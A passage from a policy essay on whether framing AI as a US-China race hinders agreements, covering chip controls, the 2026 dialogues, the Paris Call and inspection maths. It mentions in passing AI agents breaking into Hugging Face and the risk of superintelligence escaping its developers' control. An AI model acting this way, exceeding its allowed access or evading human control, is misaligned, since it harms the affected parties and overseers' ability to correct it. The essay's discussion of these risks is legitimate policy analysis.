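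Perplexity has one practical advantage in China's case. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its perplexity without the developer's permission, so outsiders could check Kimi or GLM against a limit on the day its weights were released, though not a model that Moonshot or Zhipu kept private.

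## How the argument affects agreements between Washington and Beijing

American companies can slow down alone only for as long as their lead lasts. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too. Critics of the race framing say it makes an agreement between the two countries harder to reach. They think it pushes China into the race that Americans already believe is under way, and makes any concession to Beijing look like a defeat.

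### The security dilemma

The idea that talk of a race can create one rests on what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to another. For example, Washington might withhold chips from China because it fears how the Chinese army might use them. Beijing could conclude that America wants to keep China weak, and pay for its own chip factories. Washington could then take the factories as proof that China was racing all along. Each government would end up with a more dangerous rival, even if both had only wanted to be safe.

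AI probably makes the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. It is also hard to tell what a model is for, and a nervous government will plan for the harmful uses. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI treaty, write that the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

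Many critics in He and Heeks's review worry that talk of an AI cold war contributes to the military build-up it describes. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI promises "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and China's army is moving towards "intelligentized warfare". These plans don't show that either side is reacting to the other, because two armies can modernise independently at the same time. A better test is a case where one side took a big step on a known date.

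### Chinese chips before and after October 2022

China's drive to make its own chips began years before the American chip controls of October 2022. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014. Its industrial plan Made in China 2025, released in 2015, made semiconductors a priority, and its 2017 AI plan listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. Washington began restricting sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019. Chinese plans from the three years before the controls may therefore have been a response to American pressure, but the earlier plans were made too soon to be.

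Chinese officials had wanted domestic chips for years, but AI companies could buy better ones from Nvidia. After 2022, the controls gave those companies their own reason to make Chinese chips work, and by 2026 Zhipu was running its models for customers on more than 100,000 of them. The controls therefore probably sped up an existing programme, but nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what would have happened if China had kept its access to Nvidia.

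Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators agreed more US curbs would only push Chinese companies further towards self-sufficiency. They may be right, but people who want Washington to drop its controls would say this even if the controls were working.

Beijing saw the controls as hostile. According to He and Heeks, it has accused Washington of a "cold war mentality" and vowed to counter American "containment". Statements by American officials had made that view easier to hold. Jake Sullivan, for example, called for the largest possible lead, which a rival could hardly see as purely defensive.

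The security dilemma fits the history of chips fairly well, though it intensified that contest rather than starting it. It doesn't yet fit superintelligence, because four years after the chip export controls, most of the visible signs still suggest that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching superintelligence first.

### How "global dominance" sounded in Shanghai

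American rhetoric can do damage separately from chip policy. Transformer, reporting from Shanghai, described a complaint about the AI Action Plan's opening line on "global dominance". The line would plausibly hurt Chinese advocates of safety guardrails, because anyone who proposes a test that would delay Chinese companies has to explain why China should accept the delay while America announces that it intends to dominate. House Speaker Mike Johnson applied the same reasoning in reverse, against an American delay, when he ruled out a moratorium.

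The complaint came from one person, however, and there is no evidence that China dropped a safety rule because of the plan. Its labelling rules took effect on schedule two months later, and its planning agency has since promised broader safety standards, though the phrase may still have hurt Chinese advocates of guardrails.

Some American hawks thought the plan was soft on China. Dodge and Hochberg count two mentions of China in it and complain that it lacks a geopolitical perspective. The document as a whole is a programme for building data centres and selling technology, but people in Shanghai had good reason to remember its first line.

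The framing also makes it politically harder in Washington to support talks with China. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

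### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Those talks became official policy in May, when Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

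Diplomats and science officials shaped an earlier round of talks under Biden. This time trade negotiators took charge, because they already met often. Researchers at a governance centre of Fudan University in Shanghai expected the talks to focus more on export controls as a result. The change could help, because trade negotiators know how to swap one concession for another, but it could also hurt, because they may know little about how a model escapes its developers' control.

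*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Unlike the AI item, the trade item includes a figure, a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion.

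The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses nearly the same words as China's text, but has "SI" where China's has "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to adopt Trump's term.

People compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It could be just as useful, since a government whose power grid fails may need to learn quickly whether the cause is an attack or runaway software. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Neither text specifies whether Washington would have had to call Beijing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

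Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In public, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

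Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in private differ. According to Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's version was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

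If Bessent is right, the new understanding is a large step because it would extend human control to every military decision. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no mention of the new understanding in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

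Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

| What was agreed | Who accepted it | What they have to do |
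|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, May and September | United States and China | Meet and exchange views |
| Incident channel, September | United States and China | Set up the channel, with no list of incidents to report |
| Memorandum on military crises, September | The two countries' armed forces | Finish it "as soon as possible" |
| Humans in military decisions, November | United States and China, according to Bessent | Nothing in writing |
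| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines |

The agreements between Washington and Beijing on AI do not require anyone to slow down, test a model before releasing it or let the other country's inspectors into a laboratory.

### Whether the framing explains the thin results

The two governments talked despite the race framing. Trump agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after saying that whoever wins AI wins. But the framing may explain what they were willing to agree on. A president who thinks that a slower pace means losing can still accept the channel and the White House Accord, because neither reduces America's lead.

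But the Paris Call suggests that the race framing doesn't fully explain why such agreements are vague. Most of the countries that signed it aren't racing each other for superintelligence, yet the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Governments often begin with vague promises, whoever their rivals are. The six countries may also have kept the wording soft because they hoped the United States would join or wanted to attract AI companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

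Both governments also lack a department that could carry out a stricter deal, such as an agreement to test each other's best models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or holding talks with a rival. China's ministries have a similar problem.

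Each side kept taking steps that the other disliked while they were talking. Before the May summit, the White House science office accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and a House committee advanced a bill to tighten chip controls, according to Fudan University. Even if the accusation is true and the bill is wise, a Chinese official deciding how much to trust the talks would see both as preparations for a long contest.

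The race argument is probably one of several obstacles to agreements between Washington and Beijing. It has done little to prevent talks and hotlines, but a deal to limit the pace of AI development would directly contradict it.

### Negotiating from ahead

Anthropic wants America to negotiate from a large lead, with the chip controls still in place. It reasons that a country gains a lot from a deal to stop the race if it expects to lose, but has little reason to sign if it is about to catch up.

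The leader's interest in a deal shrinks as its lead grows, so America might see little need to use its leverage when that leverage was greatest. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a similar plan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumes an American government with a large lead would still want a safety agreement. The paper doubts that the Trump administration would, because the administration has said it intends to dominate AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

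China would also have to tolerate the growing American lead. According to the paper, it might do so because its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Beijing might take a comparable risk if it saw that American AI was rapidly improving itself. The years in which the United States was building its leverage could therefore be the most dangerous.

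After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that "fairness" between the countries meant rejecting zero-sum games and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance must not become a tool to lock in existing advantages, as Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Negotiators often accept terms they earlier rejected in public, but Anthropic's plan depends on China accepting something very close to what Wang ruled out.

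Anthropic wants the United States to negotiate from a lead of 12 to 24 months, but four years of chip controls haven't produced a lead that large. The company would argue that Washington has never properly enforced the controls.

### Negotiating now

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues for cooperating now because America could lose in three ways by racing: China might win, the race might start a war, or the winner might lose control of what it had built, in which case both countries would lose. The third danger gives each government a reason to want the other to be careful, which isn't true of most weapons, since America would be glad if a Chinese missile failed to launch.

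The paper nonetheless expresses caution about treaties. It predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits based on counting chips would weaken over time. It describes joint research on making AI safe as more promising, beginning with Chinese experts joining existing international forums.

It also suggests that the United States could give its safety methods away. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This needed no inspectors, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want the locks, and the United States was safer if the Soviets used them.

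American AI companies may find it harder to share safety methods, because a method that gets an AI system to do reliably what its owner wants also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Sharing it could help Chinese companies catch up. Methods for detecting a system that has started to misbehave carry less of this risk, so it would be sensible to share those first.

### Expecting China to cheat

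Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, think that no agreement is worth having. They believe China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party prevents its enforcement in China. They compare China to interwar Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles, and to the Soviet Union, which they say had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control treaties.

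They also cite "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for civilian use. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. The example is a good warning against sharing AI in the name of cooperation, but it is less relevant to limits on AI, because the plan was meant to spread nuclear technology.

The history of arms control is more mixed than proponents of the race argument suggest. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors checked that the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles between them. The Soviet Union, though hostile to the United States, kept to the treaty for years under inspection. Its successor, Russia, apparently broke it later, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

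Chinese negotiators also doubt that American promises will last. A later president could drop Trump's promises as fast as Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and American courts can't enforce a rule after it has been revoked.

Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, without asking for anything in return. They cite estimates that America's control over these inputs will last another five to ten years. Meanwhile, they think America should move "as quickly as possible". Their case for speed depends almost entirely on the belief that nobody could verify a deal.

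### What inspectors would have to find out

Some promises need no verification, such as the one to use the incident channel, because America is no worse off than before if China doesn't use it. The promise about military decisions is much harder to check. An inspector who saw an officer approve every target would also need to know whether the officer had studied the computer's advice or approved it within seconds. Engineers could also change the software as soon as the inspector left.

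A promise to limit the pace of development would require inspectors to find out at least four things:

- where each country keeps its advanced chips;
- whether those chips are training a stronger model or only serving customers;
- how capable the models are that companies have not released;
- how much of the research AI systems are doing by themselves.

Chips are the easiest to inspect because only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide when it needs so much electricity. It is harder to find out what the data centre is running, and someone can carry a trained model out on a few drives. Dodge and Hochberg say that none of the things that matter, from computing time to engineers, can be inspected. They are mostly right about engineers and stolen models but too pessimistic about large clusters of chips.

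Inspectors could also do harm, because someone who can see how a company trains its models may be able to copy them. Dodge and Hochberg say that countries that cheated on arms control learned much about other countries' weapons through it. Each government would have to decide whether it could accept foreigners looking that closely. AI might eventually reduce the risk by checking records without showing them to a human from the other side.

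Inspections don't have to be perfect, though how good they must be depends on how much the two sides distrust each other. In the RAND model's table where racing is very dangerous, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. Let *p* be the chance, before any inspection, that the rival is cheating, and *d* the chance that inspectors would catch it. If they find nothing, and never accuse an honest country, the chance that the rival is keeping its promise is

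(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*).

A government that thinks cheating is as likely as not needs inspectors with a slightly better than even chance of catching it. If it puts the chance of cheating at 80 percent, they must catch about 88 percent of it, and at 95 percent, more than 97 percent. The formula leaves out the benefit of deterrence, since a country that expects to be caught may not cheat.

Race framing can block an agreement even when both sides are willing to talk. It leads each government to believe that the other would do anything to win, so each demands more proof of compliance than inspectors can provide. Doubt about verification then strengthens the argument for speed, because if nobody could catch China cheating, American restraint might slow only the United States.

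If the American lead is about six months, it may be too late to respond to a violation that inspectors discover after a year. Inspectors would need nearly permanent access, similar to what Amodei wants for outside evaluators inside American companies. Neither government has offered the other such access.

But the alternative has the same weakness, because Washington has to know where chips go to deny them to China. Dodge and Hochberg describe how poorly it tracks them now. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably held restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to others through cloud services. The tracking their policy needs would also give inspectors much of what they need to count chips under a treaty.
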